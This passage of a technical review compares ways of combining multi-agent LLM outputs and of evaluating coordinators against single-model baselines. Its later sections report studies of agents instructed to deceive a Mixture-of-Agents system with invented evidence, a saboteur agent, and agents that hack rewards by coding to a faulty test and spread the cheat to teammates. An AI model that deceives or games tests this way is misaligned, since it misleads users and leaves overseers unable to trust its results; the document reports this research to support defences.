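The union contains nearly all the important messages, but also twice as many false alarms. Keeping only messages that appear on at least two lists retains most of the important ones and removes most of the others. Repeated calls to one model share mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller in practice, but a designer can test every threshold on saved lists without calling the model again. A model that merges the lists is worth its price only if it beats the best of these rules.

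### The writer's strength

The same candidates can lead to very different results depending on which model combines them. *Attention-MoA* (2026) changed only the model that combined the answers in a multi-agent system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 91.2 percent on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, scoring 78.3 percent, although it did well on that test when it answered alone.

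A model's own accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will combine answers. In the geography test, too, the least accurate model wrote answers that were better than any single model's. Khairi and colleagues' comparison of Gemma models and Command A suggests that size still matters, perhaps because the writer has to keep track of several long texts and resolve their contradictions. Maryanskyy and colleagues' result may reflect the choice of Sonnet to rewrite Opus's answers more than it reflects synthesis in general, so a designer who sees a similar failure should try at least one other writer before abandoning synthesis.

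Training can also improve the last step, and selection is often easier to train. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a developer can mark every candidate right or wrong before training begins and reward the model for picking a right one. A model that learns to write its own answers produces new ones throughout training, and each needs checking. Checking takes little work when the answer is a number, but much more when it is a program with slow tests or a report that a judge must grade.

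### How much the candidates differ

Neither selection nor synthesis helps much when the candidates are nearly identical. Khairi and colleagues varied the candidate pool while keeping Command A as the writer and the reward model as the selector. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 prompts, averaged over ten languages.

| Candidates | Pick | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each of five models | 61.0% | 65.4% |
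| The same, with a much smaller Gemma model | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| One answer from each of four models | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| Five answers from DeepSeek-V3 | 58.9% | 59.0% |

Fusion beat selection by 4.4 points when the five answers came from different models, but the lead disappeared when all five came from one model. Replacing one model with a weaker version made little difference to either method. A mix of models isn't always necessary, because fusion did beat selection on five of Command A's own answers in the earlier test. Khairi and colleagues sampled those answers at a higher temperature than they normally used for the mixed pools, so the answers may have differed more from one another.

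Maryanskyy and colleagues report that when all three candidates came from Opus, all 756 of the independent judges' verdicts were ties. They conclude that repeated Opus answers are indistinguishable and give a selector no basis for choosing. That would be surprising for stories and poems written at a temperature of 0.7, and OpenRouter measured a large gain from fusing two Opus runs. The judges may not have been sensitive enough to detect the differences.

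Differences among right answers don't help a selector. *Semantic Voting* (2026) compared ways of choosing among programs by running them. On average, a right program was available but not chosen on only 1.5 to 2.7 percent of problems, which left little room for one method to beat another. On one benchmark, the methods that ran the programs scored within one or two points of each other. More failures came from problems that no candidate had solved. Before comparing ways to produce the final answer, a designer should check the gap between the present system and an oracle that always picks a right candidate when there is one. When the gap is this small, improving the candidates is more useful.

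### What the grader rewards

The choice of grader can affect which method appears to win. In Khairi and colleagues' Chinese test with Command A, selected answers had a win rate against Gemini 3.5 points higher than fused answers. But when GPT-4o compared the two methods' answers directly, it preferred the fused answer in 55 percent of cases and the selected one in 38 percent.

Graders also disagree when answers are close in quality. Wu and colleagues had a second model grade 30 of their research tasks. The two graders agreed on 22 tasks about whether the council or direct fusion did better, but on only 18 about whether the council or Claude Opus 5 did. They almost always agreed that the council did better than Grok alone, which it beat by more than 25 points on average. Before choosing a method because it leads by a point or two on open-ended answers, a designer should check that a second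 grader also finds the lead. Neither grader should have helped pick or write the answers.

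## Deferring to the stronger agent and guarding against a bad one

If one agent is known to be better at a task than the others, a coordinator can return that agent's answer and ignore the rest. This prevents weaker answers from making a good one worse, but the result is only as reliable as the chosen agent. Agents that discuss a problem as equals, without a coordinator, must decide among themselves whether to defer to the stronger agent.

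### Teams that know who the expert is

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested how well multi-agent teams use their best member. Four agents first answered alone, then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

Three of the tests were ranking tasks from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In Student Body President, they ranked four candidates for election. The error is the total distance between the team's positions and the correct ones, so an item in third place that belongs in first adds two. The agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small, old models. The expert was the only agent given the information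 behind the correct ranking.

Pappu and colleagues ran each task with and without telling the team who the expert was, and also had the expert answer alone. The drop in error from naming the expert shows how much of the team's excess error over the expert comes from failing to identify the expert. The rest comes from failing to use what the expert knows. The last two columns below are calculated from the average errors.

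| Task | Team not told | Team told | Expert alone | Cost of not identifying | Cost of not using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 | −0.3 | 10.6 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

On the two survival tasks, nearly all of the shortfall came from failing to use the expert rather than failing to identify it. Every agent was instructed to adopt the expert's complete ranking and change it only for a specific reason, but telling the agents who the expert was made almost no difference. On the election task, the shortfalls from the two failures were much closer in size.

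The teams did badly only when one agent knew more than the others. When all four agents had the expert's information, the team's errors were 16.2, 19.1 and 1.8, about the same as a single expert's, so discussion alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

On the moon task, an automatic prompt search found a prompt that told agents to copy the expert exactly unless they met a very high standard of proof. This stronger instruction cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8, about two-thirds of the way to the expert's 13.6. A program that returned the expert's ranking would have closed the whole gap without any discussion.

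A team can't simply defer to one agent when each agent knows something different. In another version of the tasks, Pappu and colleagues divided the expert information among the four agents, so the team had to combine it. Telling the team who knew what lowered the error on the election task from 5.0 to 3.8, compared with 2.6 for one agent that had all the information. On the moon task, the error fell only from 30.1 to 29.4, compared with 15.9 for one agent that had all the information.

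### The same question on benchmarks

The second set of tests used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here the "expert" changed from question to question. It was a model that had answered correctly before the discussion, chosen at random if there were several, or the model with the highest accuracy on that benchmark if all were wrong. Naming the expert therefore gave the team information from the answer key. For SimpleQA, the prompt described the expert's first answer as "known to be correct", which was false whenever all four models were wrong.

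| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team not told | Team told | Best single model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

On these benchmarks, teams that did not know who their best member was fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of the oracle, which the study calls the "best member". Teams that did know fell 3.7 to 24.2 percent short, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The study's headline gives the first range as the shortfall even for teams that know their best member.

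Failing to identify the expert was the larger problem on the benchmarks. It lowered scores by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 5.9 for failing to use the expert. The finding that failing to use the expert is the main problem therefore depends on the survival tasks and the small models that did them.

A live system has no answer key to show which agent is strongest, so the useful comparison is between a team that isn't told this and the best single model. The team scored 0.5 to 2 points lower on four benchmarks, a gap too small to be meaningful with 100 questions. It scored 10.5 points lower on MATH-500, where GPT-4o-mini scored 73.5 percent alone and its teammates scored between 33.5 and 59.5 percent. Changing the format removed most of that loss. The team scored 71 percent when agents could skip a turn if they had nothing to add, and 70 percent when they debated.

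Discussion beat a plain vote on all five benchmarks. The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 alone scored 29 percent and the other three models scored 12.5 to 15 percent. The vote scored 14 percent and the discussion 28 percent, so the weaker agents must often have switched to GPT-5's answer without being told to. In the earlier experiments where voting beat debate, the agents were usually copies of one model, so there was no stronger member to follow.

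### Adopting a view or weighing it

Pappu and colleagues explain the poor results on the ranking tasks with a distinction from the philosophy of authority. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski defend the *preemption thesis*, which holds that the judgement of a recognised authority should replace a layperson's own reasoning instead of being added to it. The alternative is to weigh the expert's opinion as one piece of evidence among others. One argument for preemption is that the expert has usually considered the layperson's reasons already, so adding them counts them twice.

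Weighing the evidence can lead to the same answer as deferring, if the weights are right. For a question with two possible answers and agents that err independently, the correct weight for an agent with accuracy p is

ln(p/(1 − p))

An expert agent that is right 90 percent of the time has a log-odds weight of 2.20. Three agents that are each right 60 percent of the time have a combined weight of only 1.22, so the expert's answer should stand even if all three agree on a different one. If they are each right 75 percent of the time, their combined weight is 3.30 and their answer should win. They need to be more accurate than that to overrule the expert if they tend to make the same mistakes. A team goes wrong when it gives every agent equal weight, as the final vote in these experiments does.

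Agents often settled on a compromise. In one discussion about ranking items for a crew on the moon, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that spacesuits control temperature. Another non-expert called these points valid, then proposed eighth place.

Gemini 3.0 Pro labelled such behaviour in about 30 conversations per task, all from teams that knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94 percent of the labels. The table shows the correlation between how often each behaviour occurred and how far the team fell short of the expert, so a positive number means that more of the behaviour tended to go with a worse result.

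| Behaviour | Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert adopts the expert's view | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert keeps its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

On two of the tasks, compromise correlated with worse results and deference with better ones. Neither the −0.27 nor any of the correlations for Lost at Sea is statistically significant. The figures also pool teams of Haiku, teams of GPT-4o-mini and mixed teams, so if one model both compromises more and is worse at ranking, the correlation could appear even if compromise did no harm. The prompt that told agents to copy the expert is better evidence, because the error fell when the instructions changed. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the compromises,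 but they did not compare models with and without that training.

Larger teams fell further behind the expert. Across teams of two, four and eight agents, team size and shortfall had correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 on all three ranking tasks, whether or not the expert was identified. Simple averaging would have this effect. If every non-expert places an item eight positions too low and the expert places it correctly, the average is off by four positions in a team of two, six in a team of four and seven in a team of eight.

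### Coordinators that hand the work over

A coordinator can avoid these negotiations by deciding which agent does what. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has trained several coordinators to do this. Like ODSA's orchestrator in the previous section, these coordinators have other models answer.

The smallest coordinator, in *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with fewer than 20,000 trained parameters. At each turn, it picks one of seven models and gives it one of three roles: a thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the current solution or asks for a revision. The system uses only the coordinator's choices and discards any text it generates. It returns the solution that a verifier accepts, or the latest output if no verifier accepts a solution within five turns.

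TRINITY averaged 70.4 percent on four sets of coding, mathematics, reasoning and knowledge questions. When Xu and colleagues let it choose roles but sent every call to GPT-5, it averaged 66.0 percent, so choosing among models added about 4.4 points. TRINITY without roles averaged 67.0 percent. These tests limited each call to 4,096 tokens. With no limit, TRINITY scored 86.2 percent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.8 percent for GPT-5 alone.

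*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model that both chooses workers and writes their instructions. It divides a question into at most five steps. For each step, it writes a subtask, names a worker and lists which earlier outputs that worker may read. For one programming question, it asked one model to devise an algorithm and another to write the code. The last worker's output is the final answer, so the Conductor's instructions to that worker determine whether the system selects an existing answer, repairs one or synthesises a new one.

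The Conductor learned to plan through reinforcement learning on 960 problems. A plan earned 0 if the program couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but the final answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was right. A smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers but scored lower. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the better instructions the larger one gave the workers.

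The Conductor gains less when its workers can do better alone. In a comparison that restricted the models' output, it scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2025, 20 points above the best worker. With full reasoning budgets, it scored 93.3 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for GPT-5 alone. Its lead on GPQA shrank from 6 points to 2.7. Some of the larger gains in the restricted comparison probably came from giving the models more room to work.

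Sakana turned both designs into commercial products. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), Fugu builds on TRINITY but drops the roles. It sends each input to one worker and returns that worker's output, which makes it a router. Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and returns the output of the last step in its plan. The table compares them with their three main workers, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The averages are calculated from the report's results.

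| System | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the best single worker on average | 58.6 | 78.2 | 70.5 |
| Fugu | 59.0 | 80.2 | 71.9 |
| The best worker for each benchmark | 69.2 | 78.2 | 72.8 |
| Fugu-Ultra | 73.7 | 82.1 | 74.4 |

Fugu has the same limitation as the routers in LLMRouterBench. It beats the best single worker on average, but a lookup table with one model per benchmark would do slightly better. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software fixes, always calling Opus would have scored ten points more than Fugu. Fugu did better than any single worker on Terminal-Bench, where it could switch from GPT-5.5 to Opus for debugging in the middle of a task. Most of the workers' scores come from the companies that make the models, so some of the gaps may be due to differences in how each company ran the tests.

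Only Fugu-Ultra beat the lookup table, and it can ask a worker to combine answers. On a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, Gemini and GPT gave partly wrong answers because Gemini inferred the wrong defence value and GPT misapplied a rule. Gemini then read both attempts in a second call and produced the right answer. In a mathematics question, GPT settled a disagreement between Gemini and Opus over one integer by redoing the calculation. Fugu-Ultra chooses which model does this final step for each question, whereas most synthesis systems always use the same model. These cases are only examples, and the report has no figures on how often such repairs succeed.

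Early users were less impressed with Fugu-Ultra than its benchmark scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who called it "incredibly slow". His usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and he found the results worse than Claude Fable's. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) presents two versions released since then, one that uses more open and specialised models to cut costs and another for complex tasks.

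A coordinator may not need training, or even a mix of models. In *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), a model manages fresh copies of itself. The manager assigns one task at a time and keeps a plan, notes and the current program in shared files. The system returns the program in the solution file. On 100 hard programming problems, this method raised the scores of five models by 3.6 to 25.6 points over a single call, at about three times the cost on average. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rose from 84.2 to 93.0 percent, about level with the 90.4 percent that Claude Fable 5 scored in a single call, at a tenth of the price.

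Some of the gain came from running the problems' public tests after each attempt and from saving work before a model reached its output limit. Qwen3.8-27B, which hit that limit in 150 of 500 single calls, gained the most. These two practices may also explain part of a trained coordinator's lead over a single call, so Gao and colleagues' simple manager is a useful baseline for trained coordinators.

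### When the trusted agent is wrong

Handing work to one agent makes that agent a single point of failure. Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time and five other agents are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, on questions with two possible answers. A majority vote of the five is right 94.2 percent of the time. If one of the five starts giving wrong answers every time, the vote's accuracy falls to 81.9 percent. If the expert starts giving wrong answers every time, the accuracy of a system that always defers to it falls from 90 percent to zero.

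Compromising gave teams some protection against a bad agent in Pappu and colleagues' experiments. The researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking for a survival task and told it to sabotage the team. The team's error rose only a little, probably because the discussion reduced the influence of the saboteur's ranking, just as it had reduced the expert's. But the researchers ran each condition only three times, none of the other agents had expert information, and nobody told the team to trust the saboteur. A team told to copy its expert might do much worse if the expert were the saboteur.

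Synthesis can be far more vulnerable to a bad agent. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested deceptive agents in a Mixture-of-Agents system with three models in the first layer, three in the second and one final writer. Without deception, the system raised Llama 3.1 70B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 38.1 to 49.2 percent. When they told one second-layer model to argue for the opposite conclusion and let it invent evidence, the win rate fell to 37.9 percent, so one bad agent out of seven cancelled the entire gain.

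The damage was greater on questions about long passages that the writer couldn't read. Each of the other agents saw only part of the passage, and the honest ones also knew the right answer. The system was right 92.8 percent of the time when all the agents were honest, but 44.3 percent when one argued against the right answer, not much better than the 37.9 percent the writer scored without help.

This was the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found, and several other results are less alarming:

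- When every agent except the writer could read the whole passage, one such agent lowered accuracy from 97.4 to 87.8 percent with Llama 3.1 70B as the writer.
- An agent that was merely misinformed, because it had received a wrong answer to explain, lowered it only to 96.4 percent.
- Larger writers resisted better on the passage questions. The same attack cost the 8-billion-parameter Llama 26 points and the 405-billion-parameter one 7. On AlpacaEval, however, a larger writer was no more robust.

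The harm also depended on which layer the deceptive agents were in. Accuracy was 23 percent with three in the first layer and 64 percent with three in the second, because the second-layer agents had read honest answers, which made their own less misleading. When the second-layer agents ignored what they read, deceptive agents did more harm the closer they were to the writer.

Wolf and colleagues tested four defences on the worst case. None needs to know which agent is deceptive.

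| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with all agents honest | 92% |
| None, with one deceptive agent | 44% |
| Tell the writer which candidates resemble one another | 55% |
| Have the writer answer from every subset of candidates, then take a vote | 61% |
| The same, but group the answers by meaning and give the writer only the larger group | 80% |
| Group the candidates by meaning and drop the smaller group before writing | 82% |

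The last defence is the most accurate and needs the least computation of the effective ones. On AlpacaEval, it restored the full win rate. It also has a drawback that barely shows up in these tests. The filter always splits the candidates into two groups, so with three candidates it always drops at least one, even when all three are honest. Synthesis is most useful when only one candidate is right, and the filter is likely to remove that candidate. It would also keep the wrong group if two of the three agents were deceptive. A designer has more reason to use it when some agents come from outside or read untrusted web pages than when all of them run under the designer's control.

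A second agent can also protect against an honest mistake if it checks the work itself. In one of Fugu-Ultra's tasks, GPT-5.5 built a package server and confirmed that it was reachable. Opus then examined the result and found that a leftover process had answered the test. GPT-5.5 used these findings to repair the server. A coordinator that accepted GPT-5.5's first report would have returned a broken server.

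### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also corrupt the others by example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. A coordinator that picked whichever candidate passed all the tests would therefore always choose one that had cheated.

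GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code instead of copying their teammate's.

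Part of the cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that had an empty record and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not read it. A designer may write such a sentence to explain the process, but the agents may take it as permission.

Agents can still copy a cheat after it has been rejected. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record then cheated. Despite the label, the record still showed them a method that passed the test. A coordinator should therefore remove a rejected cheat from anything other agents can read, rather than just label it.

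The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Only 32 percent did so when the first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so starting a new conversation for each task removed most of the effect.

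Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each could see the previous code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and the record did not show whether code had been accepted. The share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came before the cheat gained approval. In the networks, they kept cheating to 12 percent instead of 30 percent. In small teams, after a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did when the record showed it as accepted. A note in the record beside an honest agent's own code made almost no difference.

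A more direct protection is to keep agents from seeing each other's work until they have finished. Fugu-Ultra already does this within a workflow, where a worker sees another's output only if the plan allows it. Sakana says it does this because the first agent would otherwise set the direction for all the others. The separation would also keep agents from seeing another agent's cheat, and it keeps their errors independent, as voting requires.

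The choice of model may matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A designer can't assume that a model that behaves well in one system will behave well in another, and testing an agent alone wouldn't show whether it copies its teammates' cheats. To see how the actual team responds, a designer can plant a cheat in the shared record during a pilot run.

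## Testing whether the coordinator earns its cost

A coordinator usually makes several model calls per question, so it should do better than one call to its best model. Doing better than that one call isn't enough to justify the extra cost, because spending the same money on the best model alone might improve accuracy as much. A fair test gives the single model the same budget and compares how many questions each system gets right.

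### Baselines at equal cost

The designer should compare the coordinator with three uses of the best single model:

- one call at its normal settings
- several calls followed by a majority vote or, for free text, the answer closest to the average
- one call with a larger reasoning budget, which lets the model write more working before it answers

The first baseline shows what the whole system adds. The other two use extra computation without letting any call read another's output, so they show what coordination adds beyond that computation. If the system gives each agent its own specialist instructions, a single model with all of them is also worth testing. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this can approximate a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay.

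*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six measures for comparing resource use: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, delay, the number of samples, and calls to tools or checkers. No baseline can match a coordinator on all six, so the designer should choose the ones that matter before seeing any results. The match doesn't have to be exact. A test can show that coordination helps only if the baseline uses at least as much of the chosen resources as the coordinator. If a baseline uses no more than the coordinator and scores at least as well, that is enough to show that coordination doesn't help.

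A debate costs more than the number of agents suggests, because the agents read each other's answers. For K agents and T rounds, the same tokens would pay for

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent samples, where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, that is 15 + 8 = 23 samples. A vote among five answers would be a weak baseline for this debate.

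The result of a comparison can depend on which resource is matched. In a pilot in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly penalise a team for reading the same instructions several times, so Yang and Shi matched written tokens and reported the tokens read separately. Buyers pay for both kinds, so money is the better measure for most purchases.

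Systems with the same token limit don't necessarily use the same number of tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) allowed each system 1,000 reasoning tokens per question. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash call used fewer than 300 on average, and a team of agents running the same model used about 500. The designer should therefore compare measured token use as well as the limits.

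### What matched comparisons have found

The largest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025). It tested a single agent and four team designs, using nine models and six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. Every system had the same tools, prompts and maximum number of steps. The table shows average success rates for the single agent and for a team in which a central coordinator assigns work and combines the results.

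| Task | Single agent | Team with a central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Software fixes | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Agents can work on parts of a financial analysis at the same time, with one reading the news and another reading company filings. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before, and the agents used up their budget on messages about work that one agent could finish in three steps. Across all four team designs, the average relative change from a single agent was −0.3 percent.

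Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The results in the table only partly support this. Of the three tasks where a single agent scored below 45 percent, the team did much better on one, about the same on another and worse on the third. The 45 percent figure also comes from dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether a task splits into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

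Yang and Shi tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. One model talked to the customer and sent instructions to a second copy that handled the database, while a third advised on company policy. This team of three could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent used in a fairly long conversation. Of the 13 combinations of model and service that passed the technical checks, the single agent did better in 12 and tied in the other. Its average lead was 28 points across the 12 combinations in the main analysis. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

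However, that team was seriously flawed because the model giving the orders couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. The result is strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against teams in general.

Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs on factual questions that take several steps to answer. With a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent and the best team, a debate, averaged 38.8 percent. At 10,000 tokens, the gap narrowed to 42.6 versus 42.3 percent. The teams did better only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, or when the researchers replaced most of the prompt text with noise. Raising the single agent's limit above 1,000 tokens also helped little, adding less than a point.

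A simple vote is also hard to beat. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design their own teams. A vote among five answers was usually more accurate than these systems, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Half of the 14 final designs from one system, AFlow, just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

A team that the researchers built by hand did far better on their synthetic finance problems, raising GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0 to 96.5 percent for about the price of the vote. But the team used ordinary program code to divide each problem and compare the results, which the vote lacked. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts this as unequal access to tools, so the code may explain more of the gain than the team does.

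Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the results of nine studies. In 123 comparisons where a team of agents beat a single call, the results also included a vote or another sampled baseline, and the team failed to beat that baseline in 53 of them. Six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so the share of such failures may be lower in the wider literature. In a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, a debate scored 56.7 percent using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1 percent using about 14,000.

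Another part of that experiment divided the evidence for each question among five copies of the model. After a debate, the copies were right 18.2 percent of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. One call with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time and used a thirtieth of the tokens. If all the evidence fits in one prompt, the designer should try a single call before building a team.

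### Fixes and breaks

A small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. A *fix* is a question that the best model gets wrong and the coordinator gets right, and a *break* is the reverse. Tran and Kiela give these counts for 1,175 questions, comparing a single agent with a team that works through the steps in order:

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 265 | 209 |
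| Only the team right (fix) | 72 | 60 |
| Only the single agent right (break) | 124 | 96 |
| Both wrong | 714 | 810 |

With Gemini, the team fixed 72 of the single agent's 786 wrong answers, or 9 percent, and broke 124 of its 389 right ones, or 32 percent. If a coordinator fixes a share *f* of wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of right ones, it raises accuracy only when the single model's accuracy is below

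f/(f + b)

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this threshold for a round of debate, but the arithmetic applies to any coordinator. Here the threshold is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.32), or about 22 percent, and the single agent was already above it, at 33 percent accuracy. A coordinator that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, which has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. Both rates may change with a new model, so the designer should measure them again after an upgrade.

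Some of the broken answers have simple causes, so they are worth reading. In 23 of Gemini's 124 breaks, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Clearer instructions for the last step might recover some of those.

### A paired test

Suppose a designer runs selection and synthesis on the same 500 questions. The two methods are both right or both wrong on 448 of them. Synthesis alone is right on 34 and selection alone on 18, so synthesis is ahead by 16 questions, or 3.2 percentage points.

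McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this difference. It ignores the 448 questions on which the methods agree and uses the other 52, which split 34 to 18. Fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, 3.6 percent of the time, so *p* is 0.036. (A common approximation gives 0.027.) The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 6.0 points. Synthesis is probably better, but the advantage could be too small to be worth paying for.

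With 50 questions and the same proportions, only synthesis would be right on about three questions and only selection on about two. Five questions can't split more evenly than three to two, so *p* is 1. Even if all five favoured synthesis, *p* would be 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so a test of this size could never detect the difference at that rate of disagreement.

The designer can work out the necessary size beforehand. *PolyRoute* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80 percent of the time at a cutoff of 0.01, where *d* is the share of questions on which only one method is right and *n* is the number of questions:

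3.42 × √(d/n)

For a cutoff of 0.05, replace the 3.42 with 2.80. In the example, where *d* is 52/500, detecting a true gain of 3.2 points then takes about 800 questions. A test with 500 questions would miss that gain about 40 percent of the time. Running both methods on the same questions saves a lot of grading. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

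A low *p* from one run can still mislead. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared ways for agents to share warnings about failed attempts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks. On the first attempt at each task there was nothing to share yet, so the systems were in effect identical. But in one run, one system solved 27 tasks that a second failed, and the second solved 9 that the first failed. This 18-point lead had a *p* of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons. With a different random seed, the second system led by 21 tasks to 18.

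Results on agent tasks like these vary a great deal between runs, because one different message can change the rest of the conversation. The designer should run both systems on each question at least twice, then average each question's results before any statistical test, because repeated runs don't count as extra questions.

### Errors that flatter a coordinator

The easiest mistake is to tune the coordinator on the test questions. If a designer tries 20 equally good versions, and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring version will appear almost 4 points better than it is, on average. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with 20 designs and no real gain, the rate of false gains was 24.6 percent when the comparison ignored the search over designs and 2.0 percent when it accounted for the search. Published scores can have this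 problem too. Li and colleagues mark one router result in their benchmark as a peak on the test set. The remedy is again to split the pilot set and use the test portion only once, at the end.

A judge that helped choose an answer shouldn't also grade it. Letting it do both exaggerated the lead of the selected answers in the earlier 42-task comparison. Grading against an answer key is best, followed by grading by people who don't know which system wrote each answer.

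A weak baseline can make any coordinator look good. Research on human teams distinguishes weak synergy, in which a team beats its average member, from strong synergy, in which it at least matches its best member. Pappu and colleagues use the strong synergy standard, and a buyer should too, by comparing the coordinator with the best single model. For a fair comparison, that model needs a good prompt and the same tools and output limit as the coordinator.

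The cost should cover everything between the question and the final answer, including all the candidates, the judge or writer, failed calls and retries. The designer should report both the average delay and the time within which 95 percent of answers arrive, because the average alone doesn't show how long the slowest answers take.

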